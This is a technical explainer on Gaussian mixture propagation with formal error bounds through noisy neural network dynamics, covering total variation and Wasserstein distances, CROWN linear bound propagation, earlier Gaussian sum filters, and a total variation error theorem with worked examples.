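# Gaussian mixture propagation with formal error bounds through neural network dynamics

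## Background: noisy neural network dynamics and two distances between distributions

Gaussian mixture propagation predicts the state of a randomly disturbed system several steps ahead. The state is a list of numbers, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. At each step, a fixed function updates the state and random noise shifts the result, so a prediction has to be a probability distribution over states. When the function contains a neural network, this distribution soon has no usable formula. The method therefore approximates it with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted average of bell-shaped distributions.

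Control engineers have approximated distributions this way for decades, but formal error bounds are recent. Such a bound is a number, computed together with the mixture, that the distance between the mixture and the true distribution cannot exceed. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2024) gave a bound in one notion of distance, and two 2025 papers from the same group at Delft University of Technology gave bounds in another.

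### The system

The model is

x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + ε_t,  with ε_t drawn from N(0, Σ).

Here x_t is the state at step t, a vector of d numbers, and the closed-loop map f gives the next state before noise. The noise ε_t is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, drawn at each step independently of the state and earlier noise. The starting state x_0 is drawn from a known distribution.

A neural network can enter f in two ways. It may be the dynamics model itself, trained on recordings of a physical system's motion to predict the next state from the current one. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) includes such a model among its test systems, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units that imitates the motion of a pendulum. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2022)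 constructs controllers for noisy network models of this kind.

Alternatively, the dynamics are known from physics and the network is the controller. If g(x, u) is the next state when the controller applies the input u in state x, and the network π chooses u = π(x), then f(x) = g(x, π(x)). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the closed loop in this form, without the noise. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) treats the case where g is linear and the noise is Gaussian, and *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) applies its analysis to networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

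The mathematics is the same in both cases because it requires only a function f that we can evaluate anywhere and whose internal structure we can inspect. When f is a learned dynamics model, however, an error bound applies only to the distribution implied by the network and the assumed noise. It does not establish whether the real pendulum moves as the network predicts.

### How the state distribution moves

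Write P_t for the state distribution, the probability distribution of x_t, and p_t for its density. If the present state were known to be x, the next one would have the distribution N(f(x), Σ), a Gaussian centred at f(x). This conditional distribution is the transition kernel. The present state is not known, so one averages the kernel over all the values it might have:

p_{t+1}(y) = ∫ N(y; f(x), Σ) p_t(x) dx.

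This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. With additive noise the same step splits into two operations. First f acts on the state, and the distribution of f(X) when X has distribution P is the pushforward of P by f, written f#P. It gives a set A the probability that P gives to all the points that f sends into A. Then the noise comes on top. The distribution of a sum of two independent random vectors is the convolution of their distributions, written ∗, so that

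P_{t+1} = (f#P_t) ∗ N(0, Σ).

If f is linear apart from a constant shift, applying it to a Gaussian state and adding Gaussian noise gives another Gaussian, so two short formulas for the mean and covariance describe the state at every time step. After a single nonlinear step, the state may no longer be Gaussian.

Suppose a one-dimensional state has distribution N(0, 1) and f is the ReLU function, max(0, x), the most common building block of neural networks. ReLU maps every negative value to zero, so the pushforward has half its probability at 0 and the other half spread over the positive numbers in the shape of half a bell curve. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 spreads the probability at 0 into a narrow peak, but the distribution stays lopsided, with a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of about 0.59. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation would put 12% of its probability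 below −0.3, whereas the true figure is about 0.07%. Carrying forward only the mean and covariance, and treating the result as Gaussian, would therefore overestimate this probability by a factor of more than 150.

The next step is harder because the density inside the integral is now itself an integral. Writing out p_t at a point y means integrating over every path that leads there, which for ten steps of a four-dimensional state is a forty-dimensional integral. Each transition kernel is a Gaussian with a simple formula, but as Figueiredo and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper, averaging these kernels gives a state distribution that is neither Gaussian nor tractable when f is nonlinear.

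Simulation avoids the integral, but its error guarantees are only statistical. One draws a starting state, runs it through f with fresh noise at each step, repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often an event occurs. This works well in practice, and researchers who derive formal bounds use it as a check. But if the state has one chance in 10,000 of ending in a dangerous region, the probability that 10,000 independent runs all miss the region is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. Statistical confidence intervals account for this by holding with a stated probability, such as 95% or 99.9%, over the draw of the samples, whereas a deterministic bound doesn't depend on the samples. In their review of earlier propagation methods, Figueiredo and colleagues found that sampling, numerical integration and methods that replace f with a Taylor expansion all lacked such a bound on the approximation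 error.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture is a distribution of the form

w_1 N(m_1, S_1) + … + w_K N(m_K, S_K),

where the weights w_k are nonnegative and add up to 1. The K Gaussians are its components. To draw from the mixture, pick component k with probability w_k and then draw from that Gaussian. (This is different from adding K Gaussian random variables, which would only give another Gaussian.) A mixture can have several peaks, long tails or a lopsided shape, and Adams and colleagues note that mixtures can come as close as one likes, in Wasserstein distance, to any distribution with finite moments of the relevant order.

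Mixtures suit this problem for a more specific reason. Suppose the present state could take only finitely many values c_1, …, c_N, with probabilities w_1, …, w_N. Then the integral in the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation becomes a finite sum, and the next state distribution is exactly

w_1 N(f(c_1), Σ) + … + w_N N(f(c_N), Σ).

Computing each component takes one evaluation of f. For example, if the state is −1 or 2 with equal probability, f is the ReLU function and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, the next state has exactly the distribution ½N(0, 0.01) + ½N(2, 0.01). The actual state distribution is continuous, so the method has to replace it with finitely many weighted points at every step. This replacement, called quantization, introduces the error.

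### Two distances

Measuring that error takes a distance between distributions, and the literature uses two. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It lies between 0 and 1. When both distributions have densities it equals half the area between the two curves.

The Wasserstein distance treats probability as a material that has to be moved. A coupling γ of P and Q is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X has distribution P and Y has distribution Q, and one can read it as a plan that says how much mass goes from each place x to each place y. For a chosen power ρ ≥ 1,

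W_ρ(P, Q) = ( inf_γ ∫ ‖x − y‖^ρ dγ(x, y) )^{1/ρ},

where the infimum runs over all couplings. With ρ = 1 this is the average distance that the mass travels under the best plan. With ρ = 2, the choice in the experiments of Adams and colleagues, long journeys count for more. The result is in the units of the state, so rescaling a coordinate, say from metres to centimetres, changes the number. Total variation has no units.

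The total variation distance can be at its maximum even when the Wasserstein distance is small. Suppose P puts all its probability on the point 0 and Q puts all of its probability on the point 0.01. The event "the state is exactly 0" has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The only possible transport plan moves everything by 0.01, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 for every ρ. If Q's point were at 1,000 instead, the total variation distance would still be 1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 1,000.

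Total variation can also be small when the Wasserstein distances are large. If P has all its mass at 0, and Q has 99% at 0 and 1% at 100, total variation is only 0.01, while W_1 is 1 and W_2 is 10.

Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to both points makes their distributions overlap almost entirely, so the total variation distance falls from 1 to about 0.04. With noise of standard deviation 0.001, the distributions hardly overlap and the distance stays within a millionth of 1. Figueiredo and colleagues give this as the reason their total variation bounds loosen as the noise shrinks. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 with or without the noise, because turning one distribution into the other means moving everything by 0.01. The lack of overlap also explains why replacing a continuous distribution with points gives a total variation distance of 1, however many points one uses, even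 though the Wasserstein distance can be tiny.

The choice of distance depends partly on what one wants to bound. Total variation directly bounds differences in the probability of any event, while Wasserstein distance is better suited to means and other moments. Both satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from P to R is at most the distance from P to Q plus the distance from Q to R. Proofs about many steps use this repeatedly to bound the total error by the sum of the error inherited from earlier steps and the error of the newest approximation.

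### What makes an error bound formal

At step t, a method with a formal bound returns an approximation P̂_t and a number θ_t, along with a proof that the distance between P_t and P̂_t is at most θ_t. The proof doesn't require computing P_t, because it uses only known properties of f, the noise and the approximation.

A formal bound is usually well above the true error. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, approximated the state distribution of a three-dimensional neural network system by weighted points and compared their guaranteed bound on the 2-Wasserstein error with a simulation estimate from 500,000 samples. After one step, the estimate was 0.0116 and the bound was 0.1214, roughly ten times as large. The estimate is very likely closer to the true error, but the true error provably stays below the bound.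 A bound can also be valid but useless, such as a total variation bound of 1, which holds for any two distributions.

How large θ_t must be depends on f. If we divide the state space into regions, called cells, and represent every state x in a cell by a single point c, the cell's location, the step uses f(c) instead of f(x). The error then depends on how far f(x) can be from f(c) within the cell. The proof needs a bound on this distance that holds for every x in the cell. Evaluating the network at a thousand points doesn't provide one, just as simulation didn't, because the worst point may not be among them.

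### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation supplies such statements. Given a network and a region of inputs, it computes two linear functions (constant terms are allowed, here and below), one provably below the output everywhere in the region and one provably above it. The standard algorithm is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) originally developed in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer. Finding the smallest change that does alter it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and an exact solver of the time could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons. CROWN instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the size of that change, which took about a minute on one processor core for networks of more than 10,000 neurons.

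The method begins with a single ReLU. Let z be the number that goes into it, and suppose z is known to lie in an interval [l, u]. If l and u have the same sign the ReLU is linear on the interval, either 0 or z, and there is nothing to approximate. The interesting case is l < 0 < u, where the graph has a kink at zero. The upper line is the chord from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

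It is valid because the graph bends upwards and so lies below its chord. The lower line passes through the origin:

ReLU(z) ≥ αz,  for any α between 0 and 1.

For positive z the line αz is at most z, and for negative z it is at most 0. The chord is the best straight line above the graph on this interval. There is no single best line below it, so the slope remains a free choice, as *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) explains. CROWN chooses 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines, which is 1 when u is larger than −l and 0 when it is smaller. A later variant, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent, according to *Beta-CROWN* (2021). For sigmoid and tanh units, tangents and chords of the curve serve as the bounding lines.

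The lines then have to travel from the output back to the input. A small network with one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show how:

F(x) = ReLU(2x + 1) − ReLU(x).

The first unit receives z₁ = 2x + 1, which lies in [−1, 3], and the second receives z₂ = x, in [−1, 1]. For an upper bound on F, the first ReLU has a plus sign in front, so its upper line goes in, ¾(z₁ + 1). The second has a minus sign, and to make the whole as large as it could possibly be one has to subtract as little as possible, so its lower line goes in, here z₂ with slope 1. That gives F ≤ ¾(z₁ + 1) − z₂. Substituting what z₁ and z₂ are in terms of x turns this into

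F(x) ≤ ½x + 3/2,

whose largest value on the interval is 2, at x = 1.

For the lower bound, the two lines swap roles, which gives F ≥ αz₁ − ½(z₂ + 1). The area rule gives α = 1, so the right-hand side is (3/2)x + ½, which can be as low as −1. With α = ¼, the x terms cancel and the bound is −¼ everywhere. The true range of F is 0 to 2, so the upper bound is exact, but the tightness of the lower bound depends heavily on the free slope α.

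Interval arithmetic, the cruder alternative, propagates ranges through the network one unit at a time. The first ReLU lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so F is bounded between −1 and 3. F could equal 3 only if the first unit were at its maximum and the second at zero, but the first reaches its maximum only at x = 1, where the second is also at its maximum. Linear bounds account for both units' dependence on the same x, and Li and colleagues give this as the reason linear bounds are tighter.

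The same procedure applies to a further layer, such as G(x) = ReLU(F(x) − 1). By the bounds just computed, F(x) − 1 lies in [−1.25, 1], so the upper line for this last ReLU is (F(x) − 1 + 1.25)/2.25. Since the coefficient of F(x) is positive, we replace F(x) with its upper line and get (½x + 1.75)/2.25. The maximum of this line is 1, which is again the true maximum, whereas interval arithmetic would give 2.

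In a network of realistic size, the same rule applies with matrices. We work backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line chosen by the sign of the coefficient in front of it, then substituting the linear layer that feeds it, until only the input x is left. The lines require intervals [l, u], which we get by running the same procedure on the part of the network before each unit. The result is one linear function a·x + b that bounds the output from above and another that bounds it from below. The maximum of a linear function over a box with centre c and half-widths r_i can be computed directly as a·c + b + |a_1|r_1 + … + |a_d|r_d. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

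The procedure applies beyond layered ReLU networks, to any operation that can be bounded above and below by linear functions on a given interval. The software that Li and colleagues describe includes sines, products and quotients. The procedure can therefore treat a neural controller and the known equations of motion that contain it as a single function f. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) uses the backward form of CROWN for functions that are not twice differentiable, such as ReLU networks, because a bound from a Taylor expansion is not valid for them.

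The tightness of the bounds depends as much on the size of the region as on anything else. In the example, cutting the interval from −1 to 1 at −½ and 0 leaves three pieces, and both ReLUs are linear on each piece. The lines are then exact, and the three ranges together give the true range, 0 to 2. Smaller cells tighten the bounds for larger networks too, but the number of cells grows quickly with the dimension of the state. Halving every side of a box makes 4 boxes in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten.

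## Gaussian mixtures without error bounds, from 1972

Gaussian mixtures entered control engineering through filtering, the task of estimating a moving object's state from noisy measurements. The Kalman filter gives an exact solution when the dynamics and measurements are linear and all the noise is Gaussian. For nonlinear systems, Alspach and Sorenson (1972), in *Nonlinear Bayesian estimation using Gaussian sum approximations*, proposed tracking a weighted sum of Gaussians instead of a single one, and noted that such a sum can approximate another density arbitrarily closely. If each Gaussian is narrow, f is nearly linear across it, and a linear function turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian.

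Prediction then works one component at a time. Take a component with weight w, mean m and covariance S, and let J be the Jacobian of f at m, the matrix of its partial derivatives there. Near m, the function is close to f(m) + J(x − m). Replacing f with this linear function and adding the noise turns the component into

N(f(m), J S Jᵀ + Σ),

with the same weight w. In a filter, each component then goes through its own Kalman update when a measurement arrives, and the components that predicted the measurement well gain weight.

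For a smooth f in one dimension, the leading error in the component's new mean is ½f″(m)s², where m is the component's current mean and s is its standard deviation. Halving s therefore cuts this error to a quarter. But a narrow component can widen as it propagates. Where f has slope 2, the standard deviation doubles at every step, so ten steps widen it about a thousandfold. Much of the later work is about repairing the mixture during propagation.

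These methods are still in use. *A Gaussian Sum Filter for Unifying Gaussian and Particle Filters* (Tsampourakis and Elvira, 2026) describes Gaussian sum filters as one of two prominent families of approximate methods for nonlinear filtering.

### Adjusting the weights

One repair is to recompute the weights. In *Uncertainty Propagation for Nonlinear Dynamic Systems Using Gaussian Mixture Models*, Terejanu, Singla and colleagues (2008) still propagated means and covariances by linearization, but chose new weights to bring the whole mixture closer to the forecast density. One of their two methods minimizes the integral of the squared difference between the two densities. The other uses the mixture's error in satisfying the Fokker–Planck–Kolmogorov equation, which governs the density of a continuous-time system. For discrete-time systems, their later paper *Adaptive Gaussian Sum Filter for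 Nonlinear Bayesian Estimation* uses the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation instead.

To see what the squared-difference criterion involves in discrete time, let p̂ be the density of the current mixture, and let p⁺ be the next density that the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation gives when p̂ stands in for the true one. The candidate for the next step is q(y) = w₁N(y; m₁, S₁) + … + w_K N(y; m_K, S_K), with the means and covariances already fixed by linearization. The new weights minimize ∫ (p⁺(y) − q(y))² dy, subject to being nonnegative and adding up to 1. Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

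- ∫ q² is quadratic in the weights and has a closed form.
- ∫ p⁺q is linear in the weights, but it contains averages over the nonlinear f and usually needs numerical integration.
- ∫ (p⁺)² doesn't depend on the weights, so the optimizer can leave it out.

The problem is convex, so it is easy to solve. But without the last term, solving it gives the best weights and not the size of the remaining difference. The target p⁺ is also computed from the approximation p̂ rather than the true density, so the criterion ignores error from earlier steps.

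### Splitting a component

Changing the weights doesn't narrow a component that has become too wide for linearization. In *Entropy-Based Approach for Uncertainty Propagation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, DeMars, Bishop and Jah (2013) therefore monitor each component during the prediction and replace it with several narrower ones when the dynamics become too nonlinear across it. They developed the method for objects in orbit, which can go unobserved for long periods.

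Krejčí and Straka, in *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Method for Uncertainty Propagation in Space Surveillance*, describe a test for when to split a mixture component. The test computes the component's differential entropy in two ways. For a Gaussian with covariance P, this entropy is ½ log det(2πeP), which grows with the volume over which the distribution spreads. The first value comes from the linearized dynamics. The second comes from the unscented transform, which sends a few chosen points, called sigma points, through the exact dynamics and takes the mean and covariance of the results. If the two values differ by more than a threshold, the method splits the component.

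Suppose the component is N(0, 1) and f is the ReLU function. In one dimension, Krejčí and Straka's version of the transform has two sigma points, here −1 and 1. ReLU sends them to 0 and 1, which have variance ¼, so the entropy is 0.73. Linearizing with slope 1 at the kink leaves the variance at 1 and the entropy at 1.42. If the threshold is a tenth of the initial entropy, or 0.14, the difference of 0.69 triggers a split.

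Krejčí and Straka point out that the threshold is hard to choose because differential entropy has no upper or lower limit. In one dimension it is negative when the standard deviation is below 0.24, so changing the units from metres to kilometres can be enough to make it negative. A threshold set as a fraction of the initial entropy is then negative too, and every component exceeds it, even under linear dynamics. Krejčí and Straka instead divide the root-mean-square error of the best linear approximation to f by the standard deviation of the output, which gives a measure between 0 and 1.

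For N(0, 1) and ReLU, the exact value of this measure is 0.52, but the estimate from the two sigma points is 0. In one dimension this estimate is 0 for every function, because a straight line passes through any two points. More sigma points help, but any test of this kind uses the values of f at only finitely many points.

**Along which direction.** Published sets of smaller components usually split a one-dimensional Gaussian, so a method has to choose a line through the mean along which to apply them. DeMars and colleagues use the direction of greatest variance, the dominant eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Tuggle and Zanetti (2017), in *Automated Splitting Gaussian Mixture Nonlinear Measurement Update*, object that the function may be almost linear in that direction, in which case the split achieves little. They choose the unit vector u that maximizes

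‖Du‖² σ_u²,

where D is the matrix of second derivatives at the mean and σ_u is the standard deviation along u with the perpendicular directions held fixed. Their work concerns measurement updates, where the nonlinear function is the measurement model. In two examples with distance measurements, their rule needed 5 and 17 components where the direction of greatest variance needed 9 and 33 for the same threshold.

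This rule doesn't work for ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so all its nonlinearity is at the kinks, where second derivatives don't exist. Everywhere else D is zero, so every direction gets a score of zero.

**Into which components.** The last step replaces the standard Gaussian N(0, 1) with a ready-made mixture of narrower ones. Mikhin and Xiourouppa (2026), in *A flexible and robust approach to univariate Gaussian splitting*, review the published sets. In those of DeMars and colleagues, the components have a standard deviation of 0.672 if there are three and 0.442 if there are five. The simplest set has two components with standard deviation 0.866, or variance ¾. Keeping the overall variance at 1 puts their means at ±½:

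N(0, 1) ≈ ½N(−½, ¾) + ½N(½, ¾).

Suppose the component to be split has mean m and covariance P, and v is a unit eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ. The two new means are m ± ½√λ v, and both new covariances are P − ¼λvvᵀ. If P is diagonal with variances 4 and 1, for example, a split along the first axis puts the new means 1 unit from m in either direction, reduces the first variance from 4 to 3, and leaves the second at 1.

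The replacement itself introduces an error, since the two-component mixture is about 0.01 away from N(0, 1) in total variation. Shifting, rotating or stretching both distributions doesn't change this distance, so it is the same for any Gaussian split this way, in any number of dimensions.

The relative error is much larger in the tails. A standard Gaussian exceeds 4 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the two-component mixture does so with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. Mikhin and Xiourouppa argue that tails matter less in tracking, since nobody expects the target to be infinitely far away, and they fit the core of the distribution instead. That is reasonable for tracking but less so for safety, where the goal is often to estimate the probability of a rare event.

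Very narrow components don't guarantee a good fit either. One published library goes up to 39 components with a standard deviation of 0.160, but Mikhin and Xiourouppa note that the rule used to produce them has the worst fit of the library's three.

### Propagating distributions through neural networks

The same ideas apply inside a network, where each layer is a linear map followed by simple nonlinear functions. In his Purdue University dissertation, *Data-Driven Uncertainty Analysis in Neural Networks with Applications to Manufacturing Process Monitoring*, Bin Zhang propagates Gaussian mixtures through the layers of deep networks and through time in recurrent ones. His method adjusts the width of the components according to how nonlinear the activation functions are. Zhang and Shin (2022), in *A Gaussian mixture filter with adaptive refinement for nonlinear state estimation*, use this method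 in a filter whose state equation is a feedforward network, which is close to neural network dynamics. Unlike the other methods in this section, theirs comes with a reported bound on the error of the estimated distribution. Such a bound certifies a particular mixture only if one can compute every constant in it for the given network.

Most of the other work propagates a single Gaussian. Moment matching computes the mean and variance of each layer's output and continues with the Gaussian that has those moments. For one ReLU with input N(μ, σ²), the exact output mean is

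μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ and Φ are the density and the distribution function of N(0, 1), and there is a similar formula for the variance. The difficulty comes with many units, because their outputs are correlated. Marginal moment matching ignores the correlations. A more expensive method called DVIA (deterministic variational inference approximation) approximates them, at the cost of passing a full covariance matrix through every layer.

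Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, went back to linearization. Their method evaluates the network at the input mean μ to get the output mean, and computes the output covariance as JSJᵀ, where S is the input covariance and J is the Jacobian of the whole network at μ. At a single ReLU, this leaves the Gaussian unchanged if its mean is at least 0 and replaces it with a point mass at 0 otherwise. They prove that no other Gaussian, counting point masses as Gaussians, is closer in total variation to the true output of that ReLU.

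The proof covers one ReLU in one dimension. For whole networks the evidence is experimental. Petersen and colleagues trained ten networks with four ReLU layers on the Iris data, a small flower classification task, and compared each method's output with a million simulated samples. They measured the overlap, which is 1 minus the total variation distance:

| Input standard deviation | Stable distribution propagation | DVIA | Gaussian fitted to 100 samples |
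|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.808 |
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.738 |
| 10 | 0.758 | 0.703 | 0.674 |
| 1,000 | 0.680 | 0.531 | 0.644 |

At an input standard deviation of 0.1, ignoring correlations reduced the overlap to 0.24 for the marginal version of their own method and 0.26 for marginal moment matching. Linearization and DVIA were about equally good in 1-Wasserstein distance, with DVIA slightly ahead at an input standard deviation of 1 (7.58 against 7.73).

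Zhang and Ching (2025), in *A Stochastic Polynomial Expansion for Uncertainty Propagation Through Networks*, address larger input uncertainties, for which linearization becomes inaccurate. They add higher-order terms to the Taylor expansion of each nonlinearity and apply these terms to independent Gaussian variables to limit computation. The amount of computation grows with the square of the layer width for a full covariance matrix and linearly for variances alone. They derive closed formulas for seven common nonlinearities and report significantly more accurate layer-wise distributions.

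All of these comparisons apply only to the networks and inputs tested, so an overlap of 0.979 on ten Iris networks doesn't bound the error on another network.

### How much error remains

Linearization can give the wrong mean even for a single ReLU. If X has distribution N(0, 1), the mean of ReLU(X) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Linearizing at the mean of X places the approximation at the kink, where the slope could be taken as 0 or 1. The linearized function is then either zero or the identity, and its output mean is 0 in both cases.

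In this case the true distribution is simple enough to compute the exact error of several approximations:

| Approximation of ReLU(X) | Mean | Total variation | 1-Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearization, slope 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Linearization, slope 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Moment matching | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Split into two, then linearization | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Moment matching gets the mean exactly right but has the largest error in total variation, because it spreads out the probability that ReLU concentrates at 0. Petersen and colleagues proved that linearization gives the best single Gaussian in total variation, but its mean is off by 0.40. Splitting first does better than either in both distances. The component centred at ½ passes through unchanged and the one at −½ becomes a point mass at 0, so the mean is ½ × ½ = 0.25.

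Applying the two-component rule again to each component gives four components, with means near ±0.07 and ±0.93, and the output mean is still 0.25. The output mean rises to 0.327 with eight components and 0.329 with sixteen. With unlimited further splitting, it tends to about 0.404, which is not the true value. Each split slightly distorts the Gaussian it replaces, and the distortions add up. Mikhin and Xiourouppa make a related criticism of applying the rule twice, because it gives all four components the same weight and so compromises the shape of the original distribution.

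A better family of splits would remove this defect, and the mixture would then converge to the true distribution. Convergence means that for any error, however small, some number of components is enough. Convergence alone doesn't give that number, or the error of the mixture just computed. Alspach and Sorenson's remark that Gaussian sums can come arbitrarily close to another density is a statement of this kind. Figueiredo and colleagues describe earlier mixture methods as mostly heuristic and without guarantees of correctness. They also prove that their own method converges. Separately, they compute an error bound for each mixture and use it to decide where to refine the mixture.

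Computing such a bound takes more information about f than these methods collect. Consider a network with three ReLU units,

T(x) = 100·[ReLU(x − 0.2) − 2ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(x − 0.3)],

which is zero except for a spike between 0.2 and 0.3 that reaches a height of 5. If X has distribution N(0, 1), it falls under the spike with probability 3.9%. Splitting X into two, four or eight components by the rule above puts no component mean under the spike. At every mean, T and its slope are both zero, so the approximation is a point mass at 0 and shows no sign that anything is missing.

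With sixteen components, one mean is at 0.233, where the slope is 100. Linearization turns that component into a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 56, and the mixture assigns 6% of its probability to values that T can never take. Doubling the number of components therefore makes the approximation much worse, and the value and slope of f at the component means can't bound the error. Linear bound propagation covers whole regions, and work from 2025 uses it to certify the error of replacing the network with a linear function.

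## A bound in total variation distance (2024)

The filters described so far split a Gaussian component when f is too nonlinear across it. Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) instead divide the state space into small regions and treat f as constant on each. The resulting error has a simple upper bound, even though this approximation sounds cruder than linearizing f.

### One component for each cell

Suppose the mixture P̂_t approximates the state distribution at step t. Divide the state space into cells R_1, …, R_K and pick a location c_k in each, usually its centre. The mixture for the next step is

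P̂_{t+1} = P̂_t(R_1) N(f(c_1), Σ) + … + P̂_t(R_K) N(f(c_K), Σ),

where P̂_t(R_k) is the probability that the current mixture gives to the cell R_k. At the start P̂_0 is the known distribution P_0, so there is no error yet.

For example, let the state have distribution N(0, 1), let f be the ReLU function and let the noise have standard deviation 0.1. Take four cells: the numbers up to 0, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and above 2. With locations −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the next mixture is

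0.500 N(0, 0.01) + 0.341 N(0.5, 0.01) + 0.136 N(1.5, 0.01) + 0.023 N(3, 0.01).

It has four separate peaks. The true distribution has a peak at 0 and a smooth slope to its right, so four cells are too few.

Every component has the noise covariance Σ at every step. If f stretches the state space, the means move further apart but the components don't widen, whereas the linearized components of the older methods could widen a thousandfold in ten steps. To improve the mixture, one splits cells rather than components, and each new cell contributes another Gaussian with covariance Σ. The number of components doesn't multiply from step to step, because it always equals the number of cells in the latest partition.

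The weights are easy to compute because P̂_t is itself a Gaussian mixture. If Σ is diagonal with standard deviations σ_i, and the cell is a box with sides [a_i, b_i], a component with mean m gives the cell the probability

∏_i [Φ((b_i − m_i)/σ_i) − Φ((a_i − m_i)/σ_i)],

where Φ is the distribution function of N(0, 1). The weight of the cell is the average of these numbers over all the components, using their own weights. If Σ isn't diagonal, one can rotate the coordinates to line up with its eigenvectors. One rotation is enough for the whole mixture because all components share Σ, and Adams and colleagues rely on the same property in their 2025 method. The recursion is still in use: Prattis, Laurenti and Dabiri (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Mixture Uncertainty Propagation*, build a controller on it.

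### The theorem

Let s(x, c) be the total variation distance between the next-state distributions from x and from c:

s(x, c) = TV(N(f(x), Σ), N(f(c), Σ)).

The main theorem of Figueiredo and colleagues is that

TV(P_{t+1}, P̂_{t+1}) ≤ TV(P_t, P̂_t) + Σ_k P̂_t(R_k) · max_{x in R_k} s(x, c_k).

The first term on the right is the error inherited from the previous step. The sum is the new error from this step. Each cell contributes its probability times the largest error from using c_k in place of another point in the cell. The sum depends on the mixture and f, but not on the unknown P_t.

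The proof uses an intermediate distribution P̃_{t+1}, which is what one would get by applying the exact dynamics to the approximate mixture P̂_t. Write p(y | x) for the density of N(f(x), Σ) at y. Then P̃_{t+1} has the density

p̃_{t+1}(y) = ∫ p(y | x) p̂_t(x) dx.

By the triangle inequality,

TV(P_{t+1}, P̂_{t+1}) ≤ TV(P_{t+1}, P̃_{t+1}) + TV(P̃_{t+1}, P̂_{t+1}).

**The inherited error.** P_{t+1} and P̃_{t+1} come from the same exact step, applied to P_t in one case and to P̂_t in the other. The difference of their densities at y is ∫ p(y | x)(p_t(x) − p̂_t(x)) dx, which in absolute value is at most

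∫ p(y | x) |p_t(x) − p̂_t(x)| dx.

Integrating over y leaves ∫ |p_t(x) − p̂_t(x)| dx, because p(y | x) integrates to 1 for each x. Half of this integral is TV(P_t, P̂_t), so the inherited error does not grow. Applying the same random update to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart. The argument doesn't show that the error shrinks, so the theorem carries it forward in full.

**The new error.** P̃_{t+1} and P̂_{t+1} both start from P̂_t, but the second replaces every x in R_k with c_k. Since the weight P̂_t(R_k) is the integral of p̂_t over the cell, the two densities differ at y by

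Σ_k ∫_{R_k} (p(y | x) − p(y | c_k)) p̂_t(x) dx.

Take absolute values inside the integral, integrate over y, swap the order of integration and divide by 2. For each x, the inner integral becomes ½∫ |p(y | x) − p(y | c_k)| dy, which is s(x, c_k). So the new error is at most

Σ_k ∫_{R_k} s(x, c_k) p̂_t(x) dx.

Replacing s(x, c_k) with its maximum over the cell leaves only the cell's probability in the integral, and this gives the theorem.

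Figueiredo and colleagues measure the error after the noise has turned the points into overlapping Gaussians. They prove that the bound can be made arbitrarily small at any fixed time step if p(y | x) depends continuously on x. With Gaussian noise, this holds whenever f is continuous, as it is for a ReLU network. In the proof, they place a cube around nearly all of the probability and divide the cube evenly into smaller and smaller cells.

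### The Gaussian formula

For Gaussian noise s(x, c) has a closed form. Let v = f(x) − f(c) be the shift between the two means, and let

δ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

which is the length of the shift measured in standard deviations of the noise. A change of coordinates turns the two distributions into Gaussians with unit covariance whose means are δ apart, and they differ only along the line that joins the means. Along that line the two bell curves cross halfway. The event that separates them best is therefore "nearer to the first mean than to the second", which has probability Φ(δ/2) under one distribution and 1 − Φ(δ/2) under the other. The difference is

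s(x, c) = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 = erf(δ/(2√2)),

where erf is the error function, another way of writing Gaussian probabilities. If Σ = σ²I, so that the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, this becomes

s(x, c) = erf(‖f(x) − f(c)‖ / (2√2 σ)).

When σ = 0.1, a shift of 0.02 is a fifth of a standard deviation, so the Gaussians mostly overlap and the formula gives 0.080. When σ = 0.01, the same shift is two standard deviations and the formula gives 0.683. For shifts that are small relative to σ, the formula is close to 0.4‖f(x) − f(c)‖/σ, so a cell's contribution is roughly proportional to the shift and inversely proportional to σ.

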